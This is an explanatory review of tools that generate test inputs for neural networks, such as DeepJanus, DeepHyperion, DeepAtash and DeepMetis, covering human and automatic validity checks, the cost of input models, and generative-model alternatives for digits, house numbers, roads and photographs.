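Testers plant known faults to prepare for unknown ones. Riccio and colleagues therefore left out one fault at a time, added all the inputs generated for faults of other types to the test set, and checked whether the larger set detected the omitted fault. It did in 82% of cases (90% for digits and 71% for gaze). The digit result is impressive because it took only about 110 extra images. For gaze, the team added about 4,600 images to a test set of 4,000. The experiment has no control that adds the same number of ordinary images, so some of the improvement may come from the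 larger size.

The experiment used weak test sets, so it shows that DeepMetis can repair a test set that lacks difficult images, but not how much it would add to a good one. Many of the digit faults are drastic, such as deleting 90% of the training data or training for one epoch instead of 12, and the ordinary MNIST test set would already detect them all.

### Which tool for which question

| What the tester wants to know | Tool | What it returns | What the tester must supply |
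|---|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of input cause failures? | DeepHyperion-CS | A map with one test per cell | Features and metrics |
| Does the system fail on this kind of input? | DeepAtash | Many failures from one part of the map | Features, metrics and a target |
| Would these tests detect a training fault? | DeepMetis | Inputs that the healthy system handles correctly | Training code and a list of faults |

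DeepHyperion-CS and DeepAtash work well in sequence, since the map from the first shows which cells are worth exploring with the second. A tester who already knows the features of interest, for example from user complaints, can skip the map and start with DeepAtash.

DeepMetis instead generates inputs that the current system handles correctly. These are useful to a team that retrains its network regularly. If a new version misreads digits that the previous one read correctly, something may have gone wrong in training. The team can't use an input from DeepAtash for this check if the previous version already failed on it.

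DeepMetis is also the hardest of the three to apply to a large system. It needs access to the training process, and checking a fault takes 20 healthy and 20 damaged networks. This is practical for a small digit classifier, but Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that running several networks on every input could be an obstacle for a self-driving car, since each network would need its own simulation.

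## Whether people and automatic checkers accept the generated inputs

Tools that move control points rely on the assumptions that the changed digit is still recognisable and still belongs to the class of its seed. Riccio and Tonella tested both assumptions in a study of invalid inputs that appeared in December 2022 and that they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. They compared five generators, of which only DeepJanus had an input model. DeepXplore and DLFuzz edit pixels, while SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change images through a generative model.

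### How the study judged an image

Each tool generated 100 images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. All except DeepJanus, which has no input model for ImageNet-1K, also generated 20 images each from ImageNet-1K. The seeds were images of the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and of pizzas for ImageNet-1K. Every generated image made the network give a different answer from the one expected for its seed.

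Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had two of them judge each image. For the digit datasets, each person chose one of the ten digits or an option for images that showed no digit. An image counted as valid if both people chose a digit and as invalid if both chose the other option. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two people disagreed, then calculated how many of the valid images still showed the class of the seed.

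Two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, checked the same images. Each uses a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the system under test. The validator measures the reconstruction error, which is how much an image differs from the autoencoder's copy of it. Images unlike the training data usually produce a larger error, so the validator rejects any image whose error is above a threshold.

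The validators set the threshold differently. DAIV needs a second dataset of images that should be invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and chooses the threshold that best separates the two datasets. SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a probability distribution to their errors and, in this study, set the threshold where it would reject 0.01% of the training images.

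The table gives the results for the two digit datasets. The last column estimates how many of the 100 images are confirmed failures, meaning that people accepted the image and still read it as a 5. The estimate is the number of images that both people accepted, multiplied by the share that kept their label.

| Dataset and tool | Valid for DAIV | Valid for SelfOracle | Valid for people | Labels kept | Confirmed failures |
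|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 89 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 98 |
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% | 69 |
| MNIST, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 56 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% | 50 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 4 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
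| SVHN, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 28 |

The validators' figures for DLFuzz on MNIST are uncertain. The paper separately reports how often each validator agreed with people, and those counts imply that DAIV accepted at least 40 of the DLFuzz images and SelfOracle at least 99.

### Why DeepJanus did well on MNIST

DeepJanus models an MNIST digit as an outline, which loses little of the digit and leaves the background black, so it preserves nearly everything that people and automatic validators need in order to accept the digit. DLFuzz and DeepXplore often add grey noise to the background. People could read a 5 through DLFuzz's noise, but the validator DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 digits that people had accepted.

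The comparison with the latent-space tools is this study's best evidence for using an input model. People accepted almost all the digits from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations as valid, but over 40% of these no longer showed a 5, compared with only 7% of the valid digits from DeepJanus. A DeepJanus failure on MNIST is therefore usually a real error by the network.

That result is better than the 2020 result, in which people recognised the seed's digit in 77% of the frontier images for the good classifier. The later study tested a different network, used only 5s and left out split votes, so the improvement doesn't show that the tool became more reliable.

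### What went wrong with house numbers

For SVHN, Riccio and Tonella used the same kind of outline model, which turns a colour photograph into a black-and-white drawing. The network and both validators were trained on colour photographs, so DeepJanus's images were unlike anything in their training data.

The two people agreed on 76 of DeepJanus's 100 house numbers, accepting 46 and rejecting 30. Both validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, rejected all 46 images that both people accepted. DAIV also rejected the other 30. SelfOracle rejected 29 of those 30, and the remaining one was the only DeepJanus house number it accepted.

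By the human standard, the validators were wrong to reject the 46 images that people could still read as digits. The 30 images that people rejected were failures of the generator, because the outlines had lost too much to be legible. The validators and the generator each account for a large part of the near-zero scores.

The generator's results look worse when we consider labels. Only about four of the 46 accepted images still looked like a 5, so a developer who investigated all 100 reported failures would find very few that two people confirm.

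Riccio and Tonella do not explain why so few images kept their labels. Tracing is a likely cause, since a brightness threshold can join a digit to a shadow or to part of a neighbouring digit, so the outline may look like another number. But realistic images can lose their labels too. SINVAD's images look like real house numbers, yet only 9% of them kept their labels on SVHN.

### DLFuzz and the need for an input model

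DLFuzz has no input model, yet people accepted its images at least as often as DeepJanus's on both datasets. Its images also kept their labels more often. In the 2020 paper, Riccio and Tonella described DLFuzz's inputs as "supposedly less realistic and less representative" than DeepJanus's. The later study shows that a generator can produce recognisable images without an input model, though it did not measure realism.

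DLFuzz achieves this by adding only faint noise, which seldom makes a readable seed illegible. DeepXplore makes stronger changes, and its lighting effect turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella conclude that imperceptible pixel changes ensure validity but add little new information to the seed.

A defender of input models can reply that a recognisable image may still be unrealistic or unlikely to occur in use. This argument is reasonable for handwriting, since people write 5s with different curves, while a working camera seldom adds noise like DLFuzz's.

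However, the study provides no direct evidence for this reply. People chose a class for each image but did not say whether it looked genuine, and nobody estimated how often such digits occur. For the house numbers in SVHN, the reply counts against DeepJanus, because a camera in normal use would not produce its black-and-white outlines. An input model can make tests more realistic only if it represents the properties that matter in the domain. The outline model does this for MNIST but not for SVHN.

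### Why agreement with people can mislead

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people in 78% of cases, and call this a good match. Their slides give 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle. But people accepted most of the images, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often, 88% of the time when averaged over the datasets in the same way.

Across the three datasets, both people rejected 95 images. DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, whether or not people had accepted them. It accepted all 65 images from the other tools that both people had rejected.

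The validators did worst on DeepXplore's MNIST digits. Both accepted all 18 digits that people had rejected, and each rejected at least 60 of the 75 that people had accepted. This may be because an almost uniformly black image is easier to reconstruct than a legible digit with a patch of random pixels.

A validator's results for the same tool can also differ between studies. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced DAIV and reported that it classified between 9% and 20% of DLFuzz's house numbers as invalid, depending on the network. In the 2022 study, DAIV accepted all of DLFuzz's house numbers.

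Despite these problems, later work has used SelfOracle in place of people. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses it to check difficult test images and cites its high agreement with people in Riccio and Tonella's study. The counts from that study do not support this use. SelfOracle can show that an image resembles the training data, but its approval is weak evidence that a person could read the image and no evidence about the label.

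Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, offer an alternative that keeps people involved. Their tool, HiL-TV, compares each changed image with its original using 13 measures, one of which is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It works as follows:

1. People label some pairs of images as valid or invalid, and a classifier learns from these labels.
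2. The classifier labels the remaining pairs about which it is confident enough.
3. A person labels a few of the uncertain pairs.
4. The classifier learns from the enlarged set, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until no pairs are left.

HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy on photographs of power-grid equipment with simulated weather and on a public dataset. Using several measures instead of reconstruction error alone raised accuracy by 15% on average. Ghobari and colleagues did not test images from an input model. Their approach could suit DeepJanus, because each generated digit can be compared with its seed, and people could label pairs in which a 5 has become a 6 as invalid. But a tester would first have to check that the 13 measures can detect such a change.

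### Small samples and split votes

The study's main limitation is that it used only one class per dataset. A small change can turn a 5 into a 6 or a 9, so a digit that resembles fewer others might keep its label more often. The results for 5s do not show how large this effect is.

Discarding split votes hardly affects DeepJanus's result on MNIST, where people agreed on 96 of the 100 images. On SVHN, it removes 24 images. DeepJanus's share of valid house numbers would be 46% if none of those 24 were valid and 70% if all were. The same calculation for DLFuzz gives 70% to 97%. DeepJanus could therefore match DLFuzz only if all of its own split-vote images were valid and none of DLFuzz's were.

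The percentages are also imprecise because the samples are small. For DeepJanus on SVHN, the 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 71% for validity and 3% to 20% for labels kept. Images from the same search may be related, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. On MNIST, nobody rejected any of the 96 digits, but the true share of invalid digits could still be nearly 4%.

The survey also required less than the study's definition of validity, which requires that a person can label an image confidently. People had to name the class, but the paper does not describe any question about how sure they were, so they may have guessed the class of some accepted images.

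### Later human studies of the digit model

Weißl and colleagues included DeepJanus in their evaluation of Mimicry, so their figures can be compared with those from 2022. They report the share of all images that kept their label, which the table converts to a share of valid images.

| Dataset | Valid, 2022 study | Labels kept, 2022 study | Valid, Weißl and colleagues | Labels kept, Weißl and colleagues |
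|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 93% | 83% | 83% |
| FashionMNIST | Not tested | Not tested | 82% | 33% |
| SVHN | 61% | 9% | 79% | 42% |

Both studies found that DeepJanus preserved most labels on MNIST but lost most on SVHN. The figures differ a lot, perhaps because Weißl and colleagues tested another network and used all the classes. They also used only ten images per tool and dataset, so one unusual image could change their figures by ten percentage points. The second measurement is useful but not fully independent, because Riccio is an author of both papers.

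The FashionMNIST result suggests that the problem extends beyond colour. Its pictures are greyscale, but shirts, coats and pullovers have similar outlines, and the details that distinguish them are often inside the outline. People could still recognise some item of clothing in most of DeepJanus's pictures, though usually not the original one.

Chen and colleagues showed ten people images produced by XMutant and by DeepJanus's random mutation, and asked them to name the digit or say that the image was not a digit. About 90% of XMutant's images were valid and about 70% kept their label after 300 iterations. Random mutation scored lower on both measures and continued to decline. These figures describe repeated mutation without DeepJanus's search, so they can't replace the results for the frontier inputs that DeepJanus finds.

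In Chen and colleagues' study, the automatic checker SelfOracle accepted 95% of XMutant's failures, so roughly a quarter of the accepted images may have the wrong label. Chen and colleagues set SelfOracle's false alarm rate at 0.05%, but they also describe 95% as its validity threshold, which would correspond to a rate of 5%. If 5% is right, SelfOracle accepted XMutant's failures about as often as it would accept ordinary MNIST digits.

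XMutant and its baseline change film reviews by replacing words or adding synonyms. Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify each review as positive, negative or invalid, and averaged five answers per review. For every version of the tools, the model classified more than 89% of the reviews as valid, and more than 75% kept their label. An advantage of this method is that it checks the label as well as validity. But the team did not compare the model's answers with people's for these reviews, so its accuracy on changed text remains uncertain.

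Other researchers have returned to human judges because automatic validators cannot check labels. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left out automatic validators for this reason. It recruited 364 participants and had two people judge each image, as in the 2022 study. It tested generative models, so it supports the method of Riccio and Tonella's study but does not measure an input model. DeepTheia's 2026 human study does not measure one either.

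### What people have said about generated roads

There is much less evidence on whether people accept generated roads. In 2020, Riccio and Tonella judged validity by the highway guideline, and Chen and colleagues checked their roads only against the three geometric constraints.

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) showed 50 participants simulated drives on roads generated by Frenetic, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The participants rated safety and realism and explained their ratings.

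Drives seemed less safe to the participants when the car left its lane, which supports road generators' use of lane departure as the failure criterion. But this criterion misses other dangers. In one of the paper's examples, a car passes the test although it drives over a speed bump at 50 kilometres per hour and heads for solid posts.

The researchers identified 141 points in the comments on realism, but only 14 concerned the road's shape, surface or structure. Nine of these were positive and five negative. Most of the others concerned the scenery, the physics or the traffic. This is weak evidence about road models, because the researchers used only three generated tests and did not ask separately about the road's shape. In the second simulator, CARLA, they also kept only the start and end points of each road segment, so participants did not see the full generated shape. A direct test would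 be to show people many generated roads, including some with very tight bends, and ask whether each could exist where the car is meant to drive.

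## Which domains have an input model and what one costs to build

A tester can use DeepJanus or DeepHyperion on a new kind of input only after somebody has written an input model for it. Zohdinasab and colleagues make this a condition of their method, and Riccio and Tonella in 2022 called it the main limitation of model-based generators. So far, models exist for only a few kinds of input, mostly those that engineers already had a simulator or drawing program for.

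### The parts of a model

An input model needs a representation with parameters, a source of initial examples, a renderer, constraints and a way to mutate the parameters. The search also needs a distance between inputs and a score for how well the system behaves. The table lists all seven for digits, roads and film reviews. The reviews are a test subject of DeepAtash, which Zohdinasab describes in her thesis.

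| Part | Digits | Roads | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Points of Bézier outlines | Control points of a centre line | Words, each marked positive, negative or neutral |
| First examples | Traced from a dataset | Generated at random | Taken from a dataset |
| Renderer | Two graphics libraries | Driving simulator | None needed |
| Constraints | Points stay on the grid, image stays close to the seed | Three geometric rules | Number of sentiment words stays close to the seed's |
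| Mutation | Shift a point by 0.01 to 0.6 | Shift a point by 1 to 6 | Replace a word, extend an adjective or repeat a sentence |
| Distance | Between pixels, heatmaps or latent vectors | Between sequences of points and angles | Between texts, heatmaps or latent vectors |
| Score | Gap in confidence | Distance to the edge of the lane | Gap in confidence |

DeepJanus uses the same search for digits and roads. Mutation is also much the same, because both models consist of control points. Riccio and Tonella had to choose or write the other parts separately for each domain. They also needed preliminary runs to find suitable settings, and chose a population of 100 for digits and 12 for roads.

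The score depends on the system's output. A digit classifier and a review classifier take different inputs, but both return a confidence for each class, so DeepAtash can use the same formula for both. A steering network returns an angle, and whether that angle is right depends on where the car ends up, so DeepAtash has to compute the road score from the drive.

Choosing a distance can add work. DeepAtash got its best results with distances in a latent space. Computing these required a variational autoencoder trained on digits and, for reviews, a Doc2Vec model, which turns a whole document into one vector. A tester who wants the best version of the tool therefore has to train a second network, even though the input model involves no learning.

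### Film reviews as a third domain

Text shows how little an input model may need. DeepAtash takes a review from IMDb, a film website, and looks up each word in a lexicon of positive and negative words. Words that are not in the lexicon count as neutral. It then makes one of three changes:

- It replaces a word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings.
- It adds "and" and a synonym after an adjective, so that "a brilliant film" might become "a brilliant and superb film".
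- It repeats a sentence.

If the number of sentiment words then differs too much from the original's, DeepAtash discards the result and tries again. This rule is meant to keep a positive review positive, but counting words ignores their context. "Not good" contains a positive word, and a synonym may match the wrong sense of the original word, so a film that is "hard" to follow becomes "solid" to follow.

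With this model, the search produced an average of 26.8 failing reviews per run in or next to the target cell, compared with 5.8 for DeepHyperion-CS. The evidence that the inputs keep their labels is weaker. Zohdinasab reports that a manual inspection of a set of DeepAtash's inputs found that all were valid and kept their labels, but the tool's own developers did the inspection. When Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge reviews with similar changes, more than 75% kept their label, so a substantial share of the failures could still be false.

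Zohdinasab warns that each new domain needs its own checks of this kind. These checks are heuristics, and nothing in the search will reveal a poor one. A lax check produces more failures, which can be mistaken for success.

### Driving, eyes, drones and medicine

Riccio and Tonella describe input models as standard practice in safety-critical fields such as automotive and aerospace engineering. Zohdinasab says they are also standard for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, because engineers often model and simulate the equipment's surroundings anyway. In these fields, the tester can start from an existing simulator and add only what the search requires.

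Eye-gaze prediction from rendered pictures, the second test subject of DeepMetis, is another example. Rendering has the further advantage that the correct answer for a new picture is known, because the parameters used to draw the eye include its direction. A mutated digit, by contrast, is only assumed to keep its seed's label.

In robotics, Zohdinasab and Andrea Doreste entered a drone version of DeepHyperion in a 2024 competition for generating drone test cases. The 2025 work on legged robots, which searched for difficult terrain, also has an input model, since a generated landscape is a structured description that a simulator turns into sensor readings and contact forces.

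Input models are less available for medicine. The papers on DeepJanus and DeepHyperion both mention medical diagnosis as a critical use of neural networks, but neither tests a medical system. An outline might describe a tumour's shape in a scan, but it would leave out tissue texture and scanner noise, which a diagnostic network may rely on just as a house-number classifier relies on colour. Building a medical model would also require specialists to say which shapes can occur in a body.

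### No effective model for photographs

ImageNet is the clearest example of a domain without an effective input model. In their 2022 study of validity, Riccio and Tonella report finding no effective model-based representation for complex images. Zohdinasab calls such a model "prohibitively expensive" for image processing.

A pizza, for example, has a circular outline, but so do plates and clocks. To make a recognisable picture, a model would also have to describe the toppings, the melted cheese, the table, the light and the camera position. A game engine could render all of this, and in 2020 Riccio and Tonella named Unity, a widely used one, as a tool for constructing image models. But the resulting model would cover only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and almost nothing in it would help to model a teddy bear.

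The tools without an input model worked better on photographs. In the 2022 study, people judged all 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations to be valid, and all 20 still showed a pizza. With so few images, the true share of invalid ones could be as high as 17%. Even so, testers of photograph classifiers have little reason to wait for a hand-written input model.

SINVAD did much worse on the same task. The two people who judged each image agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 images, and accepted 6 of those. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations both generated their images with BigGAN, a large generative adversarial network, but SINVAD changes the network's input vector, while Feature Perturbations changes the output of its first layers. A tester therefore needs a good image generator, but the choice of which numbers to change also matters, as it does with control points.

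### What it costs to build

The papers on DeepJanus and its successors describe the effort of building an input model but don't give it in hours. Zohdinasab says that carefully engineering features, metrics and input models is not trivial and may limit where the method can be applied. The DeepHyperion follow-up implies 11 person-hours for digits and 8 for roads, but these cover only the rating of features and would be in addition to the time spent building the input model.

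The software behind DeepJanus gives some idea of how much work an input model takes to build. Potrace, LibRsvg and Cairo convert the digits. For roads, the Shapely library does the geometry, and the BeamNG driving simulator does the rest from a text file of road points. Riccio and Tonella wrote the constraints, the mutations and the code that connects these programs. A tester who also had to write the driving simulator would have far more work to do.

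Testers can also spread the work of building a model over several uses. DeepHyperion, DeepMetis and DeepAtash reused DeepJanus's model of digits, and a company could use one road model to test every new version of its driving software. Reuse in another domain is riskier. Applying the digit model to house numbers saved the work of writing a new one, but produced only about four confirmed failures in 100.

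### What it costs to run

Running time depends mainly on the system under test. A digit test takes milliseconds and a drive takes minutes, so Zohdinasab and colleagues allowed one hour for each digit run in the 2021 experiment and ten hours for each road run.

Repeated runs multiply these times. The digit experiment had 30 runs for each of three DeepHyperion maps and two competing tools, or 150 hours in total. The road experiment had ten runs for each of five maps and for DeepJanus, or 600 hours. Testing a single system in practice would take far less time, but one ten-hour run for each of the five road maps would still occupy a computer for about two days.

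A tester can't simply use the same settings for a road search as for a digit search. With a population of 100 and 4,000 generations, DeepJanus tries about 400,000 mutated digits. If a drive takes three minutes, testing the same number of roads would take more than two years.

Surrogate models save time by predicting the result of a drive. Zohdinasab ran DeepAtash on roads with and without them, within the same time budget. Without a surrogate, it found no failing road in or near the target cell in any run. With a linear regression surrogate, it found such roads for every combination of features and completed up to 199 more search rounds. A linear model is suitable because it has few parameters and can learn from the few drives that a search has time to run.

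Testing the network offline, by comparing its steering angles with recorded ones, also avoids running a simulator, but it may show an improvement while missing a decline in driving. In Zohdinasab's experiment, retraining the driving network on roads from DeepAtash-LR reduced its mean squared error on the original test data from 0.0006 to 0.0003. In simulation, however, the share of ordinary roads that the car completed fell from 100% to 93% for one of the three combinations of features, though this drop was not statistically significant.

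### What the road model leaves out

Riccio and Tonella's road model varies only the shape of a single road, and leaves out slopes, changes of weather and other traffic.

A tester could add each of these as a parameter if the simulator supports it, but the number of possible tests would grow quickly. In the 2018 braking study by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, four variables for weather and road had 11,242 combinations. At 1.2 minutes per simulation, running each combination once would take more than nine days, even if the car and the pedestrian always started the same way. A richer model takes longer to write and to search, so the tester has to decide which omissions matter most for the system's requirements.

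Omitting some features from the model also makes failures easier to interpret. If a car leaves its lane on a flat road in clear weather with no traffic, the cause must lie in the shape of the road or in how the network steers.

### From the simulator to a real car

DeepJanus, DeepHyperion and DeepAtash-LR all tested a simulated car in BeamNG, so their experiments do not show whether a real car would leave its lane on the same roads. Testing this would require building or finding roads of the same shape, driving them with the same network, and comparing the results with those for roads that caused no trouble in simulation.

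The experiments also had an advantage that a manufacturer would not, because the driving network was trained on BeamNG's camera images and the test images looked like its training data. A network for a real car is trained mostly on real footage. In a simulator, its input would contain unfamiliar asphalt, grass and light, and it might fail because of the rendering rather than the bend. DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers were unlike their classifier's training data in the same way.

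The choice of seeds gives some protection against this. DeepJanus starts only from roads on which the car keeps its lane, so a network that could not drive on the simulator's images would yield no seeds, and the tester would notice. But a network might handle gentle simulated roads and still start to fail at a lower difficulty than it would on real ones. The simulator's physics can cause similar errors in either direction, for example if its tyres grip better than real ones.

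Simulated failures are still useful as candidates for a much smaller number of track tests. Searching for failures on the track itself would be far too slow and dangerous. The candidates most worth checking are roads that real engineers might build and on which the simulated car fails repeatedly.

### Trained generators as the alternative

Testers who cannot write a model can train one. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, presented at the testing conference ICST in 2025, compares three types of generative model: variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. It covers five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and ImageNet's teddy bears and pizzas.

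All three used the same evolutionary search, so differences between them come mainly from the generative models. For each combination of model and task, the team produced 100 seeds and kept those the classifier under test recognised. The search then kept 25 latent vectors at a time for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first image the classifier got wrong. The team ran everything with two step sizes, one ten times the other. Two of the 364 participants judged each failing image.

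The costs differ enormously. These are the times on a single graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090:

| Dataset | Training: VAE | Training: GAN | Training: diffusion | One image: VAE | One image: GAN | One image: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min | 9 min | 6.8 h | 0.3 ms | 0.7 ms | 961 ms |
| SVHN | 1.6 h | 1.4 h | 9.5 h | 4.1 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h | 7.5 h | 6.0 h | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms | 1,903 ms |
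| ImageNet | 42 h | 360 h | 0.5 h | 11.9 ms | 20.7 ms | 1,946 ms |

The half-hour for ImageNet is much less than the time needed to train a diffusion model from scratch, because the team adapted Stable Diffusion, which others had already trained at great expense. They also adapted it to only two classes, one at a time. If half an hour is the time for one class, all 1,000 would take about three weeks.

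The next table gives the number of failing images that both people accepted and that still showed the seed's class. Each cell lists the number for the smaller step, then the larger.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2, 36 | 5, 42 | 6, 12 |
| House numbers | 7, 8 | 5, 15 | 15, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 29, 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9, 9 | 23, 23 | 39, 46 |
| Pizzas | 21, 15 | 36, 44 | 65, 63 |

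Simple models are enough for digits, but diffusion models are clearly better for photographs. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs, but its counts at the larger step are 37 for diffusion and 5 for GANs, a ratio of about seven. Across all tasks and steps, the generators caused 1,819 failures, of which people confirmed 634 (35%) as classifier errors. A developer who investigated every failure would spend about two-thirds of the time on images that were not confirmed errors.

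The ranking also depends on giving every model the same number of seeds instead of the same amount of time. On pizzas with the larger step, the diffusion model needed an average of 12.5 rounds of 25 images per seed. At nearly two seconds per image, that is about 12 minutes of computing for each confirmed failure. The same calculation gives just under a minute for the GAN and about a second for the VAE, although three-quarters of the VAE's seeds were unusable. Counting training time or generating several images at once would narrow the gap. Still, a tester with a fixed amount of computing time might get more confirmed failures from the VAE by giving it more seeds.

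#### Control and validity compared

An input model lets a tester specify what may change, while a trained generator offers much less control. The benchmark's search keeps each number in a latent vector within the range observed for that generative model, and preliminary experiments showed that this was essential for validity. But these limits have no meaning that a person could check against a requirement. The paper describes such constraints as less intuitive and interpretable than the preconditions of ordinary software.

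A latent space can be large. Stable Diffusion's latent vector has 16,384 numbers, about 20 times the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, whereas a road with ten control points has 20 coordinates.

Labels are less certain for GAN and diffusion seeds than for VAE seeds. A VAE seed begins as a real image with a known label, but GAN and diffusion seeds are new images whose expected label is the class the team requested. The only check before the search is that the classifier under test assigns the same label. If the generator produces a poor teddy bear and the classifier still labels it a teddy bear, the seed already has the wrong label. The diffusion model also followed its text prompt less closely after the seed stage, because the team lowered the setting that controls this from 3.5 to 1.4. This allows more variety but makes it easier for the image to drift from its class.

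Overall, the benchmark showed no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels, but house numbers from the diffusion model are a marked exception. People confirmed 15 of 66 failures with the smaller step and only 4 of 95 with the larger one.

The benchmark included no tool with an input model, so the nearest comparison is with DeepJanus's results from 2022. On handwritten digits, people confirmed 89 of DeepJanus's 100 failures, while the best result in the benchmark with the larger step was 42 of 96, from the GAN. DeepJanus did worse on house numbers, with about 4 in 100 confirmed, compared with 15 of 66 for the diffusion model with the smaller step. The exact gaps mean little because the classifiers and seeds differed and DeepJanus changed only 5s. But both gaps are large, and they fit what the outline model can and cannot represent.

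### Combining written and learned parts

Recent tools reduce the work by learning some parts of the model and keeping others explicit. DeepTheia, which Zohdinasab first described in her 2024 thesis, is the most direct example. It still uses curves for digits, where a good model exists, but uses Stable Diffusion for photographs, where none does. Generating photographs this way is slow. At the benchmark's rate of about two seconds per image, a three-hour run can generate only about 5,500, which may be one reason DeepTheia's maps of pizzas and teddy bears had fewer filled cells than those of the training images.

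In STELLAR-D, the 2026 tool for testing conversational systems, a language model writes the requests and is in effect the renderer, so nobody has to write rules for producing sentences. But while a drawing library reliably puts a curve where its control points specify, a language model may leave out a detail or add one, so the guarantee covers the parameters but not the text.

Checking the output afterwards can restore part of the guarantee if a program can measure that output. AmbieGenVAE, the 2024 road generator, searches a learned latent space but outputs a list of road points, so the competition's framework could test every road for crossings and sharp bends before simulating it. About 97% of the roads passed. A tester can therefore generate roads with a network and use the written rules to reject invalid ones. No such rule exists for a photograph of a pizza, so people or another network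 must check it.
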